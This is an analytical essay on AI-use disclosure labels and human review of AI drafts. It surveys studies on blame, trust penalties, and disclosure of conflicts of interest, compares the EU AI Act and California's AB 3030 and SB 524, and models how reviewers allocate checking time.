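*AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) came closer to testing disclosure, because some of its participants had no AI to blame. In the study, 113 students exchanged text messages with a stranger who worked for the researchers and followed a script. After some small talk, the pair had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people, of whom the top five would get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger either agreed with the student or refused to. Some students used WhatsApp, while others used Google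 Allo, which suggested AI-generated replies they could send with one tap.

Afterwards, the students assigned percentages of responsibility for the outcome to themselves and their partner, and Allo users could also assign some to the AI. After failed conversations, WhatsApp users assigned 83.5% to their partner, while Allo users assigned 64.0%. The shares they assigned to themselves hardly differed (16.5% and 20.1%). Allo users assigned the remaining 16% or so to the AI, compared with about 4% after successful conversations. The partner had never used a suggested reply, so students who blamed the AI for the partner's messages were blaming it for words a person had written.

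The two results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI, whereas Hohenstein and Jung added an AI to a conversation between two people. People can shift some blame to an AI from a person who would otherwise bear nearly all of it, and still blame the AI less than they would have blamed another human.

Another difference between the tasks is that the students were judging someone who had just spent ten minutes refusing to cooperate, and blaming the AI was a charitable way to explain this. The bank employees had taken part in something harmful, but the scenario described no specific behaviour that needed an excuse. Only Allo users saw "AI" among the possible answers, which may have prompted some of them to use it. The comparison after failed conversations included only 24 students per app, and the apps differed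 in more than their suggested replies.

Other research has found similar results. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed selfish advice. They rated the adviser's responsibility at 37.8 on average if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people blamed AI and humans to a similar degree for bail decisions. Blame may also depend on people's opinions of AI. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), a study of 48 people, those who expected automation to be perfect blamed the AI more and the human analyst less.

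### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The blame falls on the operator and protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Hohenstein and Jung borrowed the phrase but reversed its meaning, since in their study the AI absorbed blame for a human.

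One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and operators relied instead on a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had ignored problems with its filters and told workers to cut corners when testing the valves. Yet two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the coverage concentrated on the operators and neglected the designers, managers and regulators.

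Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is, but they are a reason to ask how much control a reviewer had. A reviewer with the hospital's accounts and a free afternoon could have found the wrong total in an AI-assisted report, but one who has to approve 200 such reports a day without the accounts probably could not. For the second reviewer, the AI label may serve mainly as proof that someone warned them.

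Whether people actually blame a reviewer more for missing an error after seeing an AI label is a separate question. Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a disease when an AI had found it. A label doesn't point to a particular error as that AI did, so it may add less blame. Researchers could test this by describing the same missed error to two groups and telling only one that the reviewer had seen a label.

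A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how a company can cite human review in its own defence. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, report that families of deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

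Killoran and Park warn that institutions can escape blame by saying that the algorithm decided, but the company in this case says in its defence that humans did. That defence doesn't show how closely those people looked at each patient's case, or how free they were to disagree with the tool. If they had little time or freedom, they would fit Elish's description. The case was still under way in April 2026.

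### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

The idea that giving a warning can make people behave worse comes from research on advisers who profit from misleading their clients. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing such a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Cain's doctoral thesis describes an experiment on this in detail.

In the study, 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Some acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The rest were estimators, who read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and made their own estimate.

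Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of them had to disclose this in large bold type under their advice.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
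| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Having to disclose how they were paid made advisers exaggerate more. Their advice was $7.10 above their private estimates with disclosure and $3.32 above without it. Estimators who saw the disclosure gave estimates that were further from the advice ($7.64 compared with $5.17), though this difference was not statistically significant. They still made larger errors, and they earned less (p = 0.052).

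The harm to estimators is less certain than the table suggests. With disclosure, their average estimate was only two cents from the true average, but their errors were larger because individual guesses missed by more in both directions. Cain also points out that participants generally undervalued the jars. So exaggerated advice was often closer to the truth, and a sensible estimator who discounted it could end up further away.

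Cain and colleagues later ran a version with house prices, which participants knew more about. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a successful 2019 replication by Sunita Sah, in which advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. But like the original, the replication found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people being advised less accurate.

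### Would an AI label make authors careless?

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice, and exaggerated to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been fairly warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

The wish to compensate has no clear counterpart in AI-assisted work, since an author gains nothing by adding errors to a draft. Moral licensing might have one, because checking an AI draft takes time. An author who has labelled the draft may feel entitled to skip the checking because readers have been told that AI was used.

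But an AI label also puts an author's reputation at risk, whereas the advisers in the coin experiment were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. An author who expects readers to be suspicious may check a draft more carefully to prove them wrong. The advisers also had no choice about how they were paid. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, nearly all the early research dealt with conflicts that advisers could not avoid. Authors can often avoid using AI, or use it less.

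Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased where they thought it was to put themselves first, because disclosure reminded them of that norm. An AI label might therefore remind a doctor of a duty to the patient, while a contractor paid per report might treat it as permission to hurry.

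Laboratory studies of disclosure in general also disagree about whether it helps. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), experiments that find benefits often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying. AI labels give readers a much vaguer warning than those experiments do.

A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes six experiments showing that people could trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it, if they felt obliged to serve the adviser's interests. Something similar could happen when a colleague admits that AI saved a day's work on a draft, because sending the draft back would undo that saving and may feel unkind.

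None of these experiments on conflicts of interest involved AI, so they are only indirect evidence of what an AI label might do. To test for moral licensing, researchers could ask people to correct AI drafts that contain seeded errors and tell only half of them beforehand that the final text will carry an AI label. If expecting the label makes people careless, that half should leave more errors uncorrected. Hazra's experiment does not settle this, because the writers had nothing to disclose to the reviewers who read their abstracts.

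### How much trust does disclosure cost?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants to measure trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure reduced trust every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

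Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed the output. It fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector.

*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller penalty. Its 1,970 participants read the same human-written news article about health. Every version had a line giving the date of its statistics, and some also stated that the article "was created with assistance from" AI tools. Participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it. The AI line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.021).

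Inattention cannot explain why this penalty was so small. When the researchers asked whether the article had carried an AI disclosure, 78.8% of participants answered correctly. Even if only half of all participants had really noticed it and the rest were unaffected, the penalty among those who noticed would be under 0.3 points. By comparison, if students' trust in the professor averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, a 16% drop would be 0.8 points.

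The size of the penalty may depend on what people are judging. Cheong's participants rated an article by a stranger, while Schilke and Reimann's students judged a professor whose job includes grading. The students may have thought the professor was avoiding work. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which reviews the obstacles to disclosure, cites research in which employees who used AI help seemed less competent and less motivated than those who had help from a person. If suspicion of laziness causes much of the penalty, the penalty will be largest where readers expect personal effort.

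The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI reduces the penalty. Reimann says trust fell even among people who used AI frequently. But in the code review experiments, engineers who used AI tools themselves did not detectably penalise authors for using them. In an essay about their work, published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

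### Why a missing label tells readers less

An author who wants to keep readers' trust has to weigh the certain cost of disclosing against the risk of exposure. If only trust matters, disclosing is the better choice when:

chance of exposure > (trust lost by disclosing) ÷ (trust lost if exposed)

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. So the finding that exposure is the worst outcome gives authors little reason to disclose if they don't expect to be found out. Many people have other reasons to disclose, such as their conscience or their employer's rules. But conscience can also discourage disclosure, because some people feel guilty about using AI for tasks they think require human effort, which *AI Disclosure with DAISY* calls "AI guilt".

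*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that scholars have most reason to under-report AI use in their most important work, because a disclosure stays attached to a publication permanently and does more harm if that publication makes the author's career. The paper also describes how authors can satisfy a disclosure rule with a vague statement, or persuade themselves that AI was only scaffolding for ideas they later made their own. It does not measure how often scholars do these things, but if its argument about incentives is right, labels will be least reliable on scholars' most important work.

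Under-reporting makes a missing label less informative. Suppose that half of 100 reports are AI-assisted. If every author discloses AI use, readers can be sure that an unlabelled report was written without AI. If authors label only one in five of the AI-assisted reports, 10 reports are labelled and 90 are not, and 40 of those 90 are AI-assisted. A missing label then lowers the chance that AI was involved only from 50% to 44%.

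Labels could even direct reviewers to the wrong reports if honest authors are also more careful. In another invented example, half of the 50 AI-assisted reports carry a label. Errors occur in 10% of these, in 30% of the AI-assisted reports whose authors stay silent, and in 10% of the reports written without AI. The rate among all unlabelled reports is then about 17%:

(25 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.10) ÷ 75 ≈ 0.17

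If authors who disclose AI use are more careful, a reviewer who concentrated on labelled reports would spend time on those least likely to contain errors. It is not known whether these authors are more careful, but an organisation could find out by checking a random sample of labelled and unlabelled reports equally thoroughly.

Organisations can also make disclosure compulsory, which Schilke and Reimann present as an alternative to leaving the choice to individuals. Authors who hide their AI use then risk punishment as well as a loss of trust if they are found out. But a rule does not make AI use easier to detect, and the more trust authors lose by disclosing, the harsher the punishment or the higher the chance of detection must be to make them comply.

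## Laws that let human review replace the AI label

Some laws that require people to disclose AI use make an exception if a person has checked the result, so readers get either a label or reviewed text. The exception protects readers only if the review is good, and the laws differ widely in how much evidence of review they require.

### Published text in the European Union

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires people and organisations that use AI systems professionally to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. No label is needed if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

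The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and delayed other important obligations, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but they did not delay this one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the only extra time on transparency went to companies supplying generative AI systems that were already on the market. They had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output in a form that software can detect. Human review of a text does not remove that separate duty.

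A deployer that breaks the disclosure rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. A hospital's spending report would need no label while it circulated only among managers. It would probably need one if the hospital posted it online without a proper review, since public services are a matter of public interest. The rule does not cover private professional correspondence or a doctor's message to a patient.

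### What counts as review, and who could prove it

The European Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling, running an automated review or giving cursory approval is not enough. If an AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find their contact details easily.

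This standard describes what reviewers do, not how many errors they find. An editor who checks every figure in an article but overlooks a wrong one has still reviewed the article, so it needs no label.

The review requirement is also hard to enforce for any single article. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) is voluntary, but the Commission and the European AI Board accept it as a way of showing compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Signatories must have a policy that names the person or organisation responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they do not have to document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

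The first draft of the code was stricter. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that it would have required publishers relying on the exception to keep logs identifying the reviewer and the date of approval. Such a log could show who approved an article and when, but not whether they checked its facts. Without a log, a regulator may have only the publisher's general policy and its assurance that someone followed it. Publishers that do not sign the code have to show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information, so some may decide to keep logs anyway.

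The exception also changes what the label means, because the law requires it only on AI text that lacks a proper review, a responsible publisher, or both. Readers cannot tell this from the EU's official icons, which describe content as AI "generated" or "modified", and the code describes the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Readers also cannot tell whether an unlabelled article is human-written, is AI text that someone reviewed, or comes from a publisher that ignored the law.

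User tests of the icons examined whether people noticed, understood and trusted them. The code mentions no test of whether the icons helped people find errors, and experiments on public reactions to labels give little reason to expect that they would.

### Overseers who must be able to stay aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for marking students' work and screening job applicants. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

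In Skitka's flight simulator research, training that explained the two kinds of automation error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. If the same is true of professionals, a provider could comply with this part of Article 14 by explaining automation bias, yet overseers would still miss problems the system did not flag.

Article 14 specifies a checking procedure only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

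None of these rules apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### A patient's message under California's AB 3030

California's AB 3030 applies to the messages that Article 50(4) leaves out. The law covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). It has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human, unless a licensed or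 certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among recent amendments to the bill.

Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight. The clinic's AI drafts a reply that suggests a strained muscle and recommends rest. The symptoms could also come from a blood clot, which needs urgent treatment. What the patient receives depends on what happens next:

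| What the clinic does | What the law requires | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft automatically | Disclaimer and contact instructions | Wrong advice with a warning and a way to reach a person |
| A nurse reads it and recognises the danger | No disclaimer | Corrected advice, with no label |
| A nurse reads it and misses the danger | No disclaimer | Wrong advice, with no label |
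| A nurse sends it without reading it | Disclaimer and contact instructions | Wrong advice, with no label, if the clinic treats it as reviewed |

The patient sees the same message in the last two cases, although the clinic has broken the law only in the last. Neither message includes the disclaimer and instructions that might have prompted a phone call. The patient's protection therefore depends on the nurse's review, and in the simulation with AI-drafted replies, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

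AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed" or require the clinic to record the review. The reviewer needs a licence or certificate, but does not have to know the patient or specialise in the medical problem. The messaging software may log who opened a draft and for how long, but the law does not require it to.

Regulators can act against facilities and clinics, and the state's medical boards can discipline doctors, but violations are hard to discover. A patient who sees no disclaimer has no reason to suspect that AI wrote the message, let alone that nobody reviewed it. A complaint is more likely to come from an employee, or from a patient whose injury leads a lawyer to ask how the clinic wrote its reply.

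AB 3030 also does not require clinics to tell reviewers anything about the AI. Under another Californian bill, AB 2575, health workers who used certain AI tools or saw their output would receive a notice that they could override the output when their professional judgement called for it, as the Assembly Committee on Health's *Health care services* (2026) described the bill in April. This notice would go to the person checking the output, whereas AB 3030's disclaimer goes to the patient.

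### Police reports need both a label and a signature

California's law on AI-drafted police reports does not let human review replace the label. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The law covers AI systems that draft reports from body-camera or car-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation.

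Californian law requires every police agency to have a policy on police reports written with AI. Under the policy, each report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The officer who prepared the report must also sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The text of the law is available from CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that tracks the state's legislation.

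The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on. An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, which would have shown how the text changed.

Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows what changed, but as with the research abstracts, the amount of editing is a poor measure of checking. Someone who also has the recording can find mistakes in the draft and check whether they remain in the signed report. The law therefore lets researchers measure how many errors officers correct, at least for events that the camera captured, although it doesn't require anyone to do so.

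The label on a police report also has a different audience. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, people who rely on a report, including prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts, should know if AI helped to write it. A defence lawyer has a strong motive to look for mistakes and can ask for the first draft. A patient also has a motive to look for mistakes but usually lacks the medical knowledge to find them, and AB 3030 doesn't provide for patients to request a draft.

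The table compares the evidence of review that each law demands.

| Law | Does review remove the label? | Evidence of each review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility | None under the code, which requires only a general policy and a responsible person or organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | It requires no label | None specified in the article |
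| California AB 3030 | Yes | None |
| California SB 524 | No | Officer's signature and the AI's first draft, plus a record of the user and recordings |

A signature alone is weak evidence of review, because an officer can sign a report without reading it. The draft and recordings make a false signature easier to expose, but only if somebody compares them. SB 524 does not require anyone to do this, and it sets no penalty of its own for agencies that do not comply.

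### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that put people in charge of checking algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to be free to overrule the algorithm or to contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green argued that people often cannot provide the oversight expected of them, because they follow wrong advice and overrule right advice. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable anyway, because an agency can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the agency that adopted the algorithm or the company that sold it.

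Green argued that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. He did not propose removing people from these decisions. None of the four provisions above requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

His argument applies less directly to drafts, because many of the algorithms he had in mind predict something nobody can yet check, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A police officer who was at the scene can compare a draft with their own memory, and a doctor can compare a reply with the patient's question and medical record. But the doctors in the simulation also had the patients' messages, so being able to check a draft does not mean people will check it well.

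The second flaw applies especially to AB 3030 and Article 50(4). Under these laws, a review not only makes AI use look acceptable but also removes the legal duty to tell readers about it. A clinic that wants to avoid the disclaimer therefore has a reason to say that someone reviewed the message, but the law gives it no additional reason to make the review thorough.

### Is a poor review still better than a label?

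Even a poor review may protect patients better than a label. Suppose a clinic uses 1,000 AI-drafted messages, of which 30 contain a dangerous error. If doctors review the messages but miss two-thirds of the errors, 20 reach patients unlabelled. If nobody reviews them, all 30 reach patients with a label, and patients would have to notice and act on 10 of the errors for the label to work as well as the review. That is a lot to expect when the error is something the message left out.

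This favours review over a label, but does not explain why the law should drop the label from reviewed messages. Keeping it might help some patients to question the remaining 20 errors. It might also lead others to ignore good advice, since people were less willing to follow medical advice labelled as AI-written even when they read that a doctor had revised it. If the label led 2% of the patients who received the 970 sound messages to ignore them, about 19 people would be affected, nearly as many as received a dangerous error. The harm would depend on how important the ignored advice was. Contact instructions are less likely to make patients ignore good advice, and AB 3030 could have kept them on reviewed messages.

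Those who favour human review can also answer Green without assuming that reviewers catch most errors. If a named person or organisation is responsible for a text, someone harmed by it knows whom to complain about or sue. The prospect of a complaint gives the responsible party a reason to review more carefully, use AI for fewer messages or buy a better system. An injured patient can bring a malpractice claim over negligent advice whether or not they know AI drafted it.

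How strong that incentive is depends on the chance that an error leads back to the clinic. In the same example, suppose that slower reading would catch ten more of the 30 errors, and that each error costs the clinic $100,000 if a patient brings a successful claim. The most that the clinic would gain from slower reading is:

10 errors × $100,000 × chance of a successful claim ÷ 1,000 messages

If one error in ten leads to a successful claim, slower reading is worth up to $100 a message, enough to pay for several minutes of a doctor's time. If only one in a thousand does, it is worth $1, less than the cost of one minute. Naming a responsible person therefore does little to improve checking if nobody traces errors back to the review. Records like those required under SB 524 could raise the chance of a successful claim, but AB 3030 does not require them.

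The incentive also has to apply to whoever controls the conditions of the review. A doctor may fear a complaint but, like the operators in Elish's account of accidents, have little control over the working conditions that lead to mistakes. Experiments on accountability suggest that simply telling such a person they are responsible may not improve their checking. The EU's rule lets a publishing company hold editorial responsibility itself, and the company can decide how many articles each editor reviews. SB 524 instead requires an individual officer to sign, and that officer may have no say in how many reports are due by the end of a shift.

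## Review procedures compared with a bare label

A reviewer with a fixed number of documents to get through in a shift cannot check all of them thoroughly. An AI label can help the reviewer decide which ones to spend time on, but a simple model shows that the benefit may be small.

### What a label is worth to a perfect checker

In this invented example, a reviewer has 200 minutes to check 100 items, half of which carry an AI label. Errors occur in 10% of the labelled items and 5% of the unlabelled ones, which makes 7.5 errors on average. The chance of catching an error depends on the number of minutes, t, that the reviewer spends on the item:

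chance of catching the error = 1 − exp(−0.5t)

By this formula, a reviewer catches 39% of errors with one minute per item, 63% with two and 86% with four, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. A reviewer who sees no labels has no reason to favour any item, so they spend two minutes on each and catch 63.2% of the 7.5 errors, or 4.74.

A reviewer who sees the labels should move time towards the labelled items until one more second would catch as many errors in either group. If a is the time spent on each labelled item and b the time spent on each unlabelled one, this happens when:

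0.10 × 0.5 × exp(−0.5a) = 0.05 × 0.5 × exp(−0.5b)

Each side of the equation is the chance that an item is wrong multiplied by the rate at which extra time raises the chance of catching the error. Rearranging gives exp(0.5(a − b)) = 2, so a − b is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39 minutes. Since a and b must average two minutes, the best split is 2.69 minutes for each labelled item and 1.31 for each unlabelled one. With this split, the reviewer catches 4.90 errors.

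The label therefore helps a reviewer catch 0.16 more errors per 100 items, about the same gain as spending seven more seconds on every item without labels. But a reviewer who spends more than about 3.4 minutes on each labelled item, taking the time from the other items, catches fewer errors than one who ignores the labels.

The benefit shrinks as AI use spreads. If 95 of the 100 items carry a label and the two error rates stay the same, the best split of checking time catches only about 0.03 more errors than equal time per item does, because a label on nearly every item gives reviewers little information about where the errors are.

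The example assumes that the reviewer knows both error rates, that authors label honestly, that errors in both groups are equally harmful and equally hard to find, and that the reviewer never marks a sound item as wrong. The label would help more if the two error rates were further apart. With rates of 20% and 5%, the gain would be 0.92 of an error. An organisation might also allow more time for review because of a label, but the example excludes this possibility.

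### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Several experiments have tested whether people also catch more errors when they work in this order.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied "cognitive forcing" procedures, which push people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people online to look at meal photographs and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Participants in the forcing groups made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

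| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the success rate, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall, forcing brought no significant gain over showing the suggestion immediately. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing groups were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% of those who saw the suggestion immediately. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the gain.

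Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing procedures in their main analysis, so these figures do not show the separate effect of judging first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested judging first directly with trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI's recommendation was wrong in half the scenarios. Every recommendation carried an AI label, so any benefit of judging first was beyond what the label alone provided.

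When the recommendation was wrong, trainees who had judged first gave fully correct answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. Both groups could revise their answers, so a second look alone cannot explain the difference. The AI still influenced trainees who judged first, who copied a wrong recommendation in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% in the other group.

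When the recommendation was right, the difference between the groups was not significant. The raw averages were 65.2% for judging first and 66.2% for seeing the AI first, but after Yan's statistical adjustments the loss from judging first is closer to four percentage points. This matters because few organisations would use an AI that was wrong half the time. If it were wrong one time in ten, the net effect per 100 decisions would be:

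(10 × 0.162) − (90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.7 more correct decisions

If the loss is four points instead of one, the same calculation gives two fewer correct decisions. Judging first is therefore most promising where AI errors are common, or where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Results among professionals are less encouraging. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases unaided and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 65% overall but fell by 7% when the advice was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing procedures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

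### Showing the AI's answer only after a disagreement

Letting people judge alone and interrupting them only if the AI disagrees takes less time than having them make every decision twice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried this with 86 people who decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, participants saw its answer along with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, which happened for about 15% of pairs, and they could then change their answer.

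Their published percentages give the following results per 1,000 pairs. The AI alone would have made 75 errors.

| Per 1,000 pairs | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that people avoided | 54 | 47 |
| Right AI answers that people rejected | 56 | 40 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 77 | 68 |

The difference in final errors was not statistically significant. The disagreement procedure seems to have helped people reject fewer correct answers, rather than catch more of the AI's mistakes. It warns people only when their first answer differs from the AI's, so no warning appeared in the roughly 19 pairs per 1,000 where both answers contained the same mistake.

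Kokje and colleagues tested an even lighter procedure, in which 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so for 26.5% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they saw every answer. They tended to look at the answer when they were unsure, and then followed it whether it was right or wrong.

### Stating error rates and confidence

An organisation could replace the label "AI-generated" with a statement of how often the AI is wrong. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people different accuracy rates for the same face-matching AI. People followed the AI more when they thought it was more accurate, although its real accuracy never changed. A general error rate can help reviewers set a sensible threshold for accepting the AI's answers, but they cannot use it to identify which answers are wrong.

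Adding a score for how similar the AI rated the two faces did not improve accuracy in Kokje and colleagues' study, even though a measure of confidence that varies from case to case looks more useful. People who could choose whether to see the score mostly asked for it when they already doubted the AI, and they then rejected its correct answers more often.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the chance that each disease was present. The researchers scored the radiologists and the AI against the combined opinion of five specialists, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

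Seeing the AI's estimates made the radiologists about 4% slower and did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and overlooking how much its estimates overlapped with what they already knew.

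Adding an explanation does not reliably solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions. People's accuracy did not change, and the most persuasive explanations also made them much slower.

### Pointing to likely errors and planting known ones

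A reviewer gains more from a warning about a particular passage than from a label on the whole document. In the earlier example of 100 items and 7.5 errors, if software flags ten items that together contain half the errors, the best split is about six minutes for each flagged item and just over a minute and a half for each of the others. The reviewer then catches 5.59 errors, a gain of 0.85, which is more than five times the gain from the AI label in the same 200 minutes.

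Highlighted passages seemed to help professional translators correct more planted errors. The benefit depends on how well the software chooses what to highlight. Boxes around suspicious areas did not stop radiologists from following an AI's wrong results. A highlight may also draw attention away from errors the software missed, and it cannot show what a text leaves out. Information about what the text was supposed to contain, such as the prompts some software engineers used when reviewing code, can help reviewers find omissions.

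Like researchers, organisations can plant errors to find out how well reviewers check. Suppose a clinic adds 20 known errors to the drafts that its doctors review, and the doctors catch 12 of them, or 60%. In the same drafts they find nine real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is:

9 ÷ 0.60 = 15

About six real errors therefore remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of real errors, including those already caught, between about 12 and 23. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to notice than the real ones, as a wrong date is easier to notice than a missing warning. The clinic would also have to record how often doctors change passages that were already correct, and remove every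 planted error before a message reached a patient.

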